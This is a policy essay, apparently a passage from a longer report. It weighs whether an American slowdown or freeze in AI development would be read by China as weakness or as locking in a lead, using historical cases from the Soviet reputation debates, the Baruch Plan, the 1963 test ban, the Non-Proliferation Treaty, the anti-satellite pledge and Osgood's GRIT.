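Hopf (1994), in *Peripheral Visions*, tested the theory against what Soviet leaders concluded from Soviet gains, such as Vietnam, Angola and Nicaragua, and Soviet losses, such as Ghana in 1966 and Grenada in 1983. If the theory were right, each gain should have taught Moscow that the Americans would give way elsewhere. But as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) report in *Revisiting Reputation*, Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from American conduct in such places. According to an essay by the political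 scientist Jonathan Mercer, which Appel (2013) quotes in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, Soviet leaders did not see the American withdrawal from Vietnam as irresolute and were surprised that the Americans had sacrificed so much for something so marginal to American interests.

Losing ground to American aid and diplomacy in the Middle East discouraged Moscow more than the invasion of Grenada did. This suggests that a state can look strong without using its most forceful instrument, so the leading AI power may be able to slow its laboratories without looking weak.

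Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) offers a psychological explanation for such findings and tests it on a series of crises before the First World War. People tend to attribute unwelcome behaviour to the other side's character and welcome behaviour to its circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its rival welcomes this, attributes it to circumstances and does not expect the adversary to back down next time. When the adversary stands firm, the rival is displeased and blames the adversary's character. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but rarely one for irresolution.

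Mercer's example from the Korean War shows that a government can badly misjudge how its rivals see it. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson feared that Chinese leaders thought the United States too weak to make a stand, but Mao believed that the Americans meant to destroy his revolution, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Richter's *Perpetuating the Cold War* finds that Washington and Moscow each worried that inaction would look weak, and that each regarded the other as essentially aggressive.

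If Mercer is right, Chinese officials might well attribute an American slowdown to a shortage of electricity. They would then accept the first part of the weakness reading, that the leader had to slow down, but not the second, that it would make concessions on other issues.

Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He tested whether governments judge threats by the other side's past actions or by its present power and interests. In cases from 1930s Europe and the Cold War, he found almost no sign that Nazi leaders or American officials predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took Soviet threats against Berlin seriously despite years of Soviet bluffing over the city. A summary from Dartmouth applies the idea to Asia. Beijing would judge whether the United States would defend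 Japan by looking at the US Seventh Fleet and American interests there, and would not much care whether Barack Obama had bombed Syria.

Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, advise caution about all three books, which rely on documents about what officials thought during or after crises. Officials seldom write down what everyone in the room already believes, so a settled view that the other side is weak could be missing from the files. Selection is also a problem, because leaders who expect to lose most by backing down will avoid it, and historians are left to study mainly the cases in which it did them little harm.

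### The statistical reply

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the critics looked for reputation at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis starts, past conduct has already shaped each side's estimate of what the other cares about. Officials then refer to the estimate without recalling where it came from. This also makes Press's contrast between past actions and interests less clear, because a government may have learned a rival's interests from its past actions.

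One example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Argentina's foreign minister had concluded from Britain's conduct in the 1956 Suez crisis and in Rhodesia that it would not fight over a colony. A historian who read only the records made after the invasion would find Argentines convinced that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them, but no direct evidence that they had reasoned from earlier cases.

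To test the argument more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo examined 2,332 militarized disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to open fighting. They coded a state as having a bad reputation if it yielded without using force, and assumed that this reputation faded by a tenth each year. A state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade, even after they accounted for military strength, alliances, distance and how often the state got into disputes. Victory had the opposite effect, with states that had not won militarily in the past ten years 50% more likely to face a challenge than states that had won the year before.

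Other governments also reacted, but less strongly. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the state that had won the concession, the increase in risk fell from over 100% to about 60%. A change of leader made no measurable difference. A state that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on such challenges.

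Yielding may not cause the later challenges. A state may yield because it is declining in a way that the measures of strength miss, and rivals may challenge it for the same reason. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also compared each pair of states with itself over time and still found the effect. That comparison accounts for lasting differences between countries, but not for a recent decline.

Sceptics of the reputation theory also cite figures. Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016), in *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart of the American Credibility Myth*, examined crises from 1945 to 2007 in which the United States threatened force to change another state's behaviour. It carried out every such threat when the target refused. Targets nevertheless gave in only 25% of the time after the Cold War, compared with 55% during it, so consistently following through did not make threats work better. But because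 the United States never bluffed in these cases, they cannot show how much bluffing would have weakened later threats. Pfundstein Chamberlain also explains that Saddam Hussein resisted in 2003 because he had survived earlier American pressure and doubted that the United States would fully carry out its threat. He was judging American resolve by past American conduct, as the reputation theory predicts.

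The finding about territory is probably the most useful for AI. It suggests that an American slowdown would affect China's expectations of the United States on AI much more than on Taiwan. Even that inference goes beyond the evidence, because the states in the data yielded in military disputes. A laboratory that delays a model because it is dangerous has not given in to anyone, though pausing after a Chinese demand would come closer to yielding.

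### Détente and the "correlation of forces"

Cold War arms control offers closer parallels, because the United States accepted limits or held back a weapon without first losing a confrontation. During détente, the easing of superpower tensions in the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear arsenals. Soviet officials discussed these years in terms of the "correlation of forces", the overall balance between the socialist and capitalist camps, including politics and economics as well as weapons.

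According to a publication of the U.S. Department of Defense, Moscow held that détente was speeding up a shift in the balance towards the socialist states. The Kremlin then had to explain why capitalist leaders would accept a policy that favoured their enemy. It could not call them stupid, because Soviet doctrine described them as deadly opponents. One answer was that many of them were "realistic", which in Soviet usage meant that they had recognized the new balance and were adjusting to it.

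This comes very close to a pure weakness reading, in which the Americans showed restraint because they had lost power and could be expected to show more as they lost more. But Soviet doctrine had predicted capitalist decline long before détente, so almost any American concession would have seemed to confirm it. The Kremlin also had to justify dealing with the enemy to a revolutionary party, and it was easier to cite American weakness than to admit that the Soviet Union needed a rest. The Pentagon had its own interest in taking the boldest Soviet claims at face value.

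If Soviet leaders believed what they were saying, they should have pressed harder. Their interventions in Angola and Ethiopia fit that expectation, at least for places that mattered less to Washington, but Afghanistan fits it badly. According to War on the Rocks' *Moscow's Clients from Kabul to Damascus*, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, was averse to intervention until the last moment and wanted to save what was left of détente. Leaders who thought the United States was finished would have had little reason to protect an arrangement with it. It seems Soviet leaders could believe that the balance of power was shifting in their favor and still value détente.

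### Carter and the neutron bomb

On 7 April 1978 President Jimmy Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, a small thermonuclear warhead designed to produce less blast and more radiation than usual (Viola 2015). The United States wanted it as a more believable threat to Soviet tanks in Europe. Viola concludes from declassified documents that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. If the deferral revealed any weakness, it was a lack of will, since neither money nor technology stood in the way of production.

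Carter presented the neutron bomb delay as a test of Soviet intentions. In *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin* (1978), the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported that his officials thought the next move was up to the Russians and hoped for limits on new weapons such as the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile. It also reported that many others in Washington doubted Moscow would make such concessions.

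Many people took the deferral for weakness, mostly on Carter's own side. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, an American television broadcast, quoted a Paris headline that he had given in to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and a London one calling him a "weak, scared man". Former president Gerald Ford attacked the decision, as did Democrats who had supported the bomb. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was furious, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. China, then hostile to the Soviet Union, was also displeased. *Peking* (1978), another report in the New Zealand paper, had "Grave error" in its headline and described the Chinese state news agency's denunciation of Soviet threats and "blackmail".

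The first public Soviet reaction was different. *Moscow* (1978), a third report in the same paper, records that the news agency Tass dismissed the deferral as Carter's tactic for winning over opinion in Western Europe so that the United States could deploy the bomb later. By June, Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, was warning in an editorial quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente* that supporters of confrontation were gaining the upper hand in Washington. Neither statement described the United States as retreating.

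Mercer's theory explains some of this. Governments and politicians who had wanted the bomb disliked the deferral and blamed Carter's character. But the theory also implies that Moscow, which had wanted the bomb stopped, would attribute the deferral to circumstances. Tass instead attributed it to a scheme, which is also an unflattering judgement of character.

Public statements may not reflect what Soviet leaders thought. Their government had run a huge propaganda campaign against the bomb. A 1977 CIA study, quoted in InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*, took the campaign as proof of how easily Moscow could damage American interests. Officials who believed the campaign had worked would have learned that pressure works. They would also have had good reason not to say so while Carter could still change his mind.

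Soviet actions don't settle the matter either. *Slow fuze on the neutron bomb*, an article in the journal Foreign Policy, notes that the Kremlin indicated that it was willing to forgo production as well. This conceded little if the Kremlin had no great need for a weapon meant to stop Soviet tanks. The Soviet Union went on deploying the SS-20, but it had begun before the deferral and might have continued whatever Carter did. Tass was right that the decision was reversible. Carter had not cancelled the programme, and Reagan reopened it, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* recounts.

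### Whether a slowdown would be a gift to China

American opponents of slowing down AI often conflate the claim that China would gain ground in capability with the claim that it would think less of American resolve. Either can be true without the other. A China short of chips might gain very little during an American pause and still decide that Washington had lost its resolve. Or China might catch up completely while believing that the Americans were as determined as ever and had made a mistake.

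Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the capability argument in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei called for slower development, independent evaluators inside laboratories and checks before each release. In Leavy's view, a country can win in AI by getting the world to build on its open-weight models or by reaching superintelligence first, and Amodei's plan threatens both. Requiring owners to withdraw faulty models would prevent open-weight releases, since nobody can recall them. Leavy argues that China already leads in open-weight models, pointing out that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

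Downloads measure how widely people use a model, not how capable it is, and a government could slow the training of new models without restricting open-weight releases. The argument about reaching superintelligence first is stronger, because a year-long unilateral pause could well erase the American lead. But it has much less force against a joint slowdown that both sides can verify. Nolan reports that the laboratory employees who signed the July statement wanted an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, and were not yet asking any company to do so. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

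None of this shows how Beijing would judge American resolve. Leavy's points about open-weight models and superintelligence would be just as strong if every official in Beijing admired the Americans for pausing. Support for the claim about perception would have to come from China, for example from officials attributing a slowdown to American timidity and then demanding more concessions on chips or acting more boldly around Taiwan. Chinese commentary on the September 2026 call is an obvious place to look, although commentators do not make policy.

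History gives some support, but only to a narrower version of the claim. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results carry over to technology, a United States that backed down on AI could expect tougher Chinese demands on AI, for instance in treaty negotiations. That would be a real setback, but a much smaller one than the attack on Taiwan that some fear a pause in training would invite.

The neutron bomb case suggests a different danger. A president who slowed AI could expect opponents and allies to call the decision weak, whatever Beijing thought. Chinese officials follow American politics, and they might reasonably take strong domestic opposition as a sign that the slowdown would not last. They would then have less reason to match it, even if they did not doubt the president's resolve.

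If Press is right that governments judge threats by power and interests, a slowdown could make American threats less believable simply by reducing American power. This would matter if AI became a large part of military strength and China drew level during the pause. Beijing could then take American warnings less seriously even if it thought American leaders were as resolute as before. A short pause that left most of the American lead intact would do little to weaken those warnings.

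## When restraint is read as locking in a lead

Carter put off the neutron bomb without asking the Soviet Union to sign anything, and the Soviet news agency Tass still called it a manoeuvre. A freeze proposal invites much more suspicion, because the leader is asking its rival to stop too. Even a leader that sincerely fears the technology should expect its rival to suspect it of protecting its lead.

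One reason rivals read a freeze as an attempt to lock in a lead is that the follower would give up its chance to catch up. The leader would give up so little that rivals can't infer anything about its motive from the offer.

The drafting process usually makes a proposal look more like an attempt to lock in a lead. The leader's experts know which activities are dangerous mainly from having carried them out, so they write rules about those. Its armed forces then review the draft and object most to limits on work they haven't finished. By the time a diplomat presents the proposal abroad, officials have often removed whatever would have hurt their own side. This can happen even if everyone involved wants the agreement to succeed.

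### Motive and effect

A rival that talks of lock-in may mean that the leader made the offer in order to stay ahead, or that the agreement would have that effect. The rival can judge the effect from the terms alone, and it can be right about the effect but wrong about the leader's motive.

The effect of an agreed freeze depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the leader stands at 100 on a capability scale and the follower at 80, and the follower is closing the gap by 5 points a year. A freeze preserves a gap that would otherwise vanish in four years. But if the leader is pulling away by 5 points a year, the same freeze leaves the follower 20 points behind after four years instead of 40. A rival that objects to a freeze because it would lock in the leader's lead is therefore assuming that the gap would otherwise narrow.

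A freeze also affects more than relative position. If the race could end in catastrophe for both sides, the follower might be better off in permanent second place than in a race it has some chance of winning. It could then have good reason to accept a freeze that it believes favours the leader.

Governments often fail to judge the leader's motives separately from its terms. A leader accused of locking in its lead tends to reply that it means well, which doesn't address a complaint about the terms. A costly signal could persuade Beijing that American fears were real, but a freeze would still favour the United States just as much. Rivals make the opposite mistake when they infer a selfish motive from a lopsided offer, since a frightened leader might have made the same one.

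### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license or inspect the rest. Only this authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, according to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

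The order of steps favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working and punishments for violators were in place. It would release its knowledge in stages as the authority took shape. But one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this order a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources early, while the United States could have abandoned the process midway and lost little. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue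 the game.

The public argument was more about the other veto, which each of the five great powers held in the UN Security Council. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use it to escape punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. The Soviet Union, which could expect to be outnumbered in most UN votes, refused to give it up. Wallace and other American critics thought the issue hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had made so much of the veto in public that he found it hard to compromise.

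Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counterproposal on 19 June. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, summarizes it. All signatories would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, while a committee worked on methods of inspection and sanctions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

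Baruch's plan may have protected the American lead during the transition, but Gromyko's reversed the order of the steps. The United States would have lost its bombs, and with them its lead, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. A rival's complaint about lock-in can be accurate even if the rival is also seeking an advantage.

In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, discusses documents from Stalin's files that show some of what lay behind the Soviet position. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In the same month as Molotov's speech, a scientific adviser warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because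 it seemed to reject verification altogether. Within a month, Molotov had proposed international inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin had agreed.

Holloway does not take this as evidence that Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin also needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to stop the United States from profiting politically from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Stalin probably would have rejected a fairer plan too, so we can learn little from his refusal about whether better terms could persuade a rival that an offer isn't meant to lock in a lead.

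American motives were mixed. Baruch had adapted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, whose drafters, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, seem to have believed it would work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman chose Baruch because he trusted him to defend American interests. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch's team would support only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. By mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

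The drafters were sincere, but they also protected the American lead. The committee's covering letter, in CIA's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), had the United States disclose its information in stages, and under the report the country could keep making bombs until the authority existed. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that American conventional forces were demobilizing rapidly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. Any American government would have wanted a similar order of steps, however much it feared an arms race.

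Molotov was right about the effect of the early stages and mostly wrong about the final one. If both sides had completed the plan, the American monopoly would have ended. The United States would have had no bombs and would have given the authority all its atomic know-how, and atomic plants would have been spread around the world, some of them presumably on Soviet territory. But the Soviet Union had to judge whether the United States would ever let the plan get that far.

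Inspection was another obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. This problem would have remained even if Baruch had put the steps in a fairer order.

At the end of December, the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The United States had about seven bombs in January 1946 and more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

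### China and the 1963 test ban

In 1963 the Soviet Union was also accused of using restraint to lock in a lead. On 5 August it joined the United States and Britain in signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States had already carried out roughly 200 such tests, while China was a little over a year from its first.

A month later, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told a Kenyan delegation why he objected. The Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963) records him as saying that the three powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they already had the essential data. He said they could still test underground, build and stockpile weapons, and pass them to allies. He added that the United States had carried out three underground tests since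 the signing, and that states without the bomb were binding their own hands and would still face nuclear blackmail.

Zhou made the same argument in private that his government made in public. Taiwan Today quotes the Chinese statement of July 1963, which accused the three powers of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly". This consistency makes it more likely that Chinese leaders believed the charge, although Zhou was also trying to win over his visitors.

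He was largely right about the ban's effect. A state preparing its first bomb finds it much easier to test in the open air, as China did in 1964, than to begin underground. The ban therefore hindered newcomers more than it hindered states that already had years of results and experience of underground testing. France, which had first tested in 1960, also refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. Since France was an American ally, its refusal can be explained by the needs of a younger nuclear programme but not by hostility to the West.

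The evidence on motive is less favourable to Zhou. The treaty exempted underground tests because negotiators couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them, although the exemption looked like a privilege for the nuclear powers. Realtime1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban* describes how Western negotiators failed to persuade Gromyko to allow inspections on Soviet soil, which they wanted so they could tell underground explosions from earthquakes.

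Still, Chinese suspicion had some basis. In a cable of 15 July 1963, since declassified, President John F. Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to stop China's nuclear weapons programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Kennedy wanted the treaty partly because he feared fallout and an arms race with Moscow, and partly to keep China from getting the bomb. A rival that attributed the treaty to only one of these motives would have been wrong.

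The Soviet government answered China in an August 1963 statement, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The Soviets pointed out that the treaty gave the United States no new right to test underground or enlarge its stockpile, since nothing had prevented either before. This was a fair reply to Zhou's claim that the treaty made those activities legal, but it didn't answer his better point, that the only activity the treaty banned was the one China still needed. The Soviets also accused Chinese leaders of caring only about getting their own bomb.

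The *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offered an alternative: a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. The first steps would include dismantling all foreign military bases, creating nuclear-free zones and ending all nuclear tests, including those underground. China had no nuclear weapons and few, if any, foreign bases, so other countries would have made the early sacrifices. Like Gromyko in 1946, the Chinese government proposed terms it could expect the leading power to refuse.

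China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In its statement that day, published by the Wilson Center (1964), the government called the test ban "a big fraud" and said that China would not have needed nuclear weapons if the world had abolished them. It also promised never to use them first. Since China had not signed the treaty, it could legally keep testing in the atmosphere, and did so until 1980. The ban did not stop China from developing nuclear weapons, and refusing to join mainly hurt its reputation. Time's *The Nonsigners* reported that the US State Department expected more than 100 countries to sign.

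### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1992

China was suspicious of non-proliferation before there was a treaty on it. According to a document in the University of Maryland's digital archive, one of China's main arguments against the test ban was that the nuclear powers were using the spread of weapons as a pretext to "manacle" China. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, Beijing denounced it as another attempt by Washington and Moscow to preserve their monopoly.

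By then this was an odd complaint. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so more than two years before that date, so the treaty would have let it and the four other nuclear powers keep their bombs while requiring all other members to forgo them. If Chinese leaders had cared only about their country's rank, they might have signed at once.

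China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until March 1992, even though the treaty's terms recognized it as a nuclear-weapon state. In the 1960s Mao's government presented itself as the champion of countries without the bomb, and it could hardly accept a privilege it had just condemned. The rival government in Taiwan had signed the treaty in China's name and held China's UN seat until 1971. China's arsenal was also very small, and its leaders feared attack by both superpowers, so qualifying for the same legal status did not make them feel they belonged with the other nuclear powers.

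The treaty's text was the same in 1992 as in 1968, but the circumstances had changed. China had built hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, so a treaty sponsored by Washington and Moscow no longer looked like a pact between two hostile superpowers. France had announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognized nuclear power outside it. Beijing was also trying to repair its foreign relations after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and it had its own reasons to want no more nuclear-armed neighbours.

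These changes came too close together to tell how much each contributed. China's nuclear progress alone doesn't explain the date well, since China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Its arsenal probably made accession safe, and diplomacy gave it a reason to join.

China's decision to stop nuclear testing fits the catching-up explanation better. It announced a suspension on 30 July 1996 and, according to Our China Story, said that more than 30 years of work had given it an effective nuclear self-defence force. Zhou had once dismissed the other powers' restraint because they had stopped only after getting the data they needed. China was now in much the same position. That September it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. India, which had a smaller, undeclared programme, refused to sign because the treaty left existing arsenals in place.

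### The anti-satellite pledge

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to strike a satellite. Debris from such tests can threaten other satellites for years or even decades (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Five months before the promise, Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites. The American commitment was unilateral, but the statement announcing it also asked other countries to stop, calling for the commitment to become "a new international norm" (Kimball, 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*).

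The United States gave up little by pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes the pledge as formalizing an implicit American policy dating from 2008, when the US Navy shot down a failing spy satellite. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* adds that the Pentagon strongly supported the pledge because debris makes it harder for the United States to use its own satellites. The United States kept its interceptor missiles and remained free to develop and deploy other weapons against satellites.

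South China Morning Post's *China warns US against attempts to dominate outer space* reports that in May 2022 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, complained that the pledge did not cover the development, deployment or use of weapons. He said China opposed using arms control to expand a unilateral military advantage. Later that year, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests*, the Chinese army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, said that the United States had begun anti-satellite missile tests in 1959, had conducted more than anyone else and no longer needed them. The commentator Hong Yuan listed other American ways of attacking satellites, including the X-37B spaceplane.

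This is almost exactly Zhou's argument from 1963, but it fits the facts less well. China had destroyed a satellite of its own in 2007, so a ban would have let it keep a tested weapon too. A ban would have locked out only the countries that had never tested one, and many of them supported it. The Chinese complaint makes more sense if it was about the whole military balance in space, because the United States was ahead and the pledge restricted only one kind of test.

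China and Russia had a rival proposal here too, a 2008 draft treaty to ban placing weapons in space and using force against objects there. It would not have banned developing or testing ground-based anti-satellite missiles, including the type China had tested the year before. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States opposed the draft for years without offering an alternative. Each side wanted to restrict the weapons in which it thought the other was ahead.

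The UN General Assembly endorsed the American approach on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* lists China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Syria among those against, while India abstained. The resolution called the commitment an "urgent, initial measure", an acknowledgement that it left much uncovered.

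Far fewer states made the commitment themselves. Canada was the first to follow the United States, in May 2022, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The Secure World Foundation later counted 37 countries besides the United States. Apart from the United States, only China, India and Russia have ever carried out such tests against satellites, and none of them has joined, so the countries that did were giving up tests they had never conducted.

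Later American conduct strengthened Li's objection. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reports that the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it was operating weapons in orbit. As Li had pointed out, the pledge never ruled this out. The admission came under a different president, so it is weak evidence of what Biden's officials intended four years earlier. The United States also seems to have kept its promise, since Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes in October 2026 that it had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008. But Congress had never written the pledge into law, so a later government could easily drop it.

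China may have turned down a measure that would have helped it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that banning tests that create debris serves every country active in space. China operates many satellites and a crewed space station, and debris endangers them no matter who created it. A ban could have made both countries safer even if it gave the United States a modest relative gain. But by joining, China would also have endorsed the American approach to space security over its own draft treaty.

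### Better terms or a smaller gap

If better terms could ease a rival's suspicion that restraint is meant to lock in a lead, the leader could offer them immediately. But if the suspicion eases only as the rival catches up, the leader has to wait or let the rival draw closer. The four cases give more support to the second possibility, partly because the leaders hardly tried offering better terms.

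After 1946 the Soviet Union narrowed the gap before the West changed its offer much. A declassified American chronology held by ICAAD records that in November 1951, two years after the first Soviet test, the United States, Britain and France proposed the gradual disclosure and verification of all armed forces and weapons. For atomic energy, they would keep the old UN plan as the basis unless someone devised one at least as effective. Moscow now had the bomb but was no readier than before to accept Western terms. It rejected the proposal that same month and again called for a convention prohibiting atomic weapons.

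By 1963 the Soviet Union was willing to sign a test ban. It then had hydrogen bombs and a large arsenal, but the terms were also much better for it, since the treaty required no foreign inspectors on its soil. Either its stronger position or the better terms could explain its willingness to sign, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a cleaner comparison, because China accepted in 1992 the same text it had rejected in 1968, so better terms cannot explain the change. The United States still had many times more warheads, but China had enough to deter an attack, and for nuclear weapons that seems to have counted as catching up.

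Catching up on one space weapon was not enough to change China's view of American restraint. Fifteen years after its own successful test, China still called the American pledge a bid for advantage, and its position has not softened since. In December 2023 China and Russia voted against another UN resolution on responsible behaviour in space, which passed by 166 votes to nine, according to the United Nations. Two years later, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) set out China's objections to American plans for missile interceptors in orbit and to what Shen described as a search for dominance. The United States had not extended its pledge to such weapons and was building more of them.

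No leading power in these cases offered to give up its advantage first and let the follower verify that it had. Stalin would very likely have kept building even with such an offer. Zhou might have refused one too, but he never received one, so the Chinese case doesn't show whether different terms would have worked.

The precedent of 1992 and 1996 may also be hard to repeat in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops bringing an advantage. China could stop testing with a much smaller arsenal than America's because that arsenal was enough. If Chinese leaders see no level of AI that would be enough, they may see any freeze before they catch up as locking in America's lead.

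## When restraint has been read as goodwill, and when it failed

In the nuclear and space cases, the leading power never gave up an advantage first and asked for something afterwards. The American psychologist Charles Osgood thought a superpower should take that approach, in small steps, and he wrote rules for it in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called the scheme GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction.

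*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a report in Harvard's student newspaper, describes a talk in which Osgood said that every military move by one superpower drew a matching move from the other and made each side look more like an enemy to the other. He hoped friendly moves would be matched in the same way. His evidence was slight. The Soviet Union had released the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, Kennedy had confirmed that U-2 spy plane flights were over, and newspaper editorials in both countries had changed their tone.

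### Osgood's rules

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of Osgood's rules, and Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, illustrate the scheme with a government that takes 50 warheads off its missiles. It would proceed roughly like this:

1. It announces the step publicly before taking it and explains that it belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Until then it keeps the plan to itself, so the rival has no time to discredit it.
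2. It makes the step checkable, for instance by removing the warheads in full view of the rival's satellites.
3. It carries out the step on schedule, even if the rival has said nothing or tension has risen elsewhere.
4. It invites a reply but does not demand one. The rival may choose what to do, and its answer need not be of the same kind or size.
5. It keeps the ability to retaliate. If the rival merely does nothing, the government goes on with further small steps. If the rival exploits the opening, the government pulls back or hits back.
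6. If the rival answers, it takes larger risks and extends the policy to other fields, such as trade, science or foreign bases.

Osgood added that the government must be sincere, since friends and enemies would soon notice if it wasn't. But he gave Soviet readers reason to doubt that sincerity by titling an early paper on the subject "Suggestions for Winning the Real War with Communism".

Bunn and Holloway compare GRIT with two other strategies. In tit-for-tat, a state takes one friendly step without asking for anything in return and waits to see how the rival responds. In conditional reciprocity, it offers, for example, to remove 100 warheads if the rival does the same. They report that statistical studies of the Cold War found GRIT more effective than tit-for-tat, because a single unexplained gesture seldom overcomes the inertia of another government's bureaucracy. Yet most of the successes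 in the history they recount came from conditional offers, which a president can defend more easily at home because the other side must also make concessions.

GRIT's first steps have to be safe, but by Kydd's logic, a dishonest state loses little by copying a step that is safe for an honest one. Osgood relied on persistence and variety to make up for this, since goodwill is harder to fake over warheads, trade and bases together than over warheads alone. But Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state that behaved well in the early rounds will do so later, when the stakes and the temptation are greater.

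A US government applying these rules to AI might announce the date on which its laboratories would switch off one large cluster of chips. It would let Chinese engineers read the electricity meters, and three months later it would switch off a second cluster even if Beijing had not replied.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called on Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. He also promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations.

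Kennedy gave up very little by pledging not to test in the atmosphere. The United States had last tested there in November 1962 and the Soviet Union in December, so neither had to interrupt a test series, and both could go on testing underground. He still drew criticism at home, where the Columbus Dispatch called his speech an "appeasement cue".

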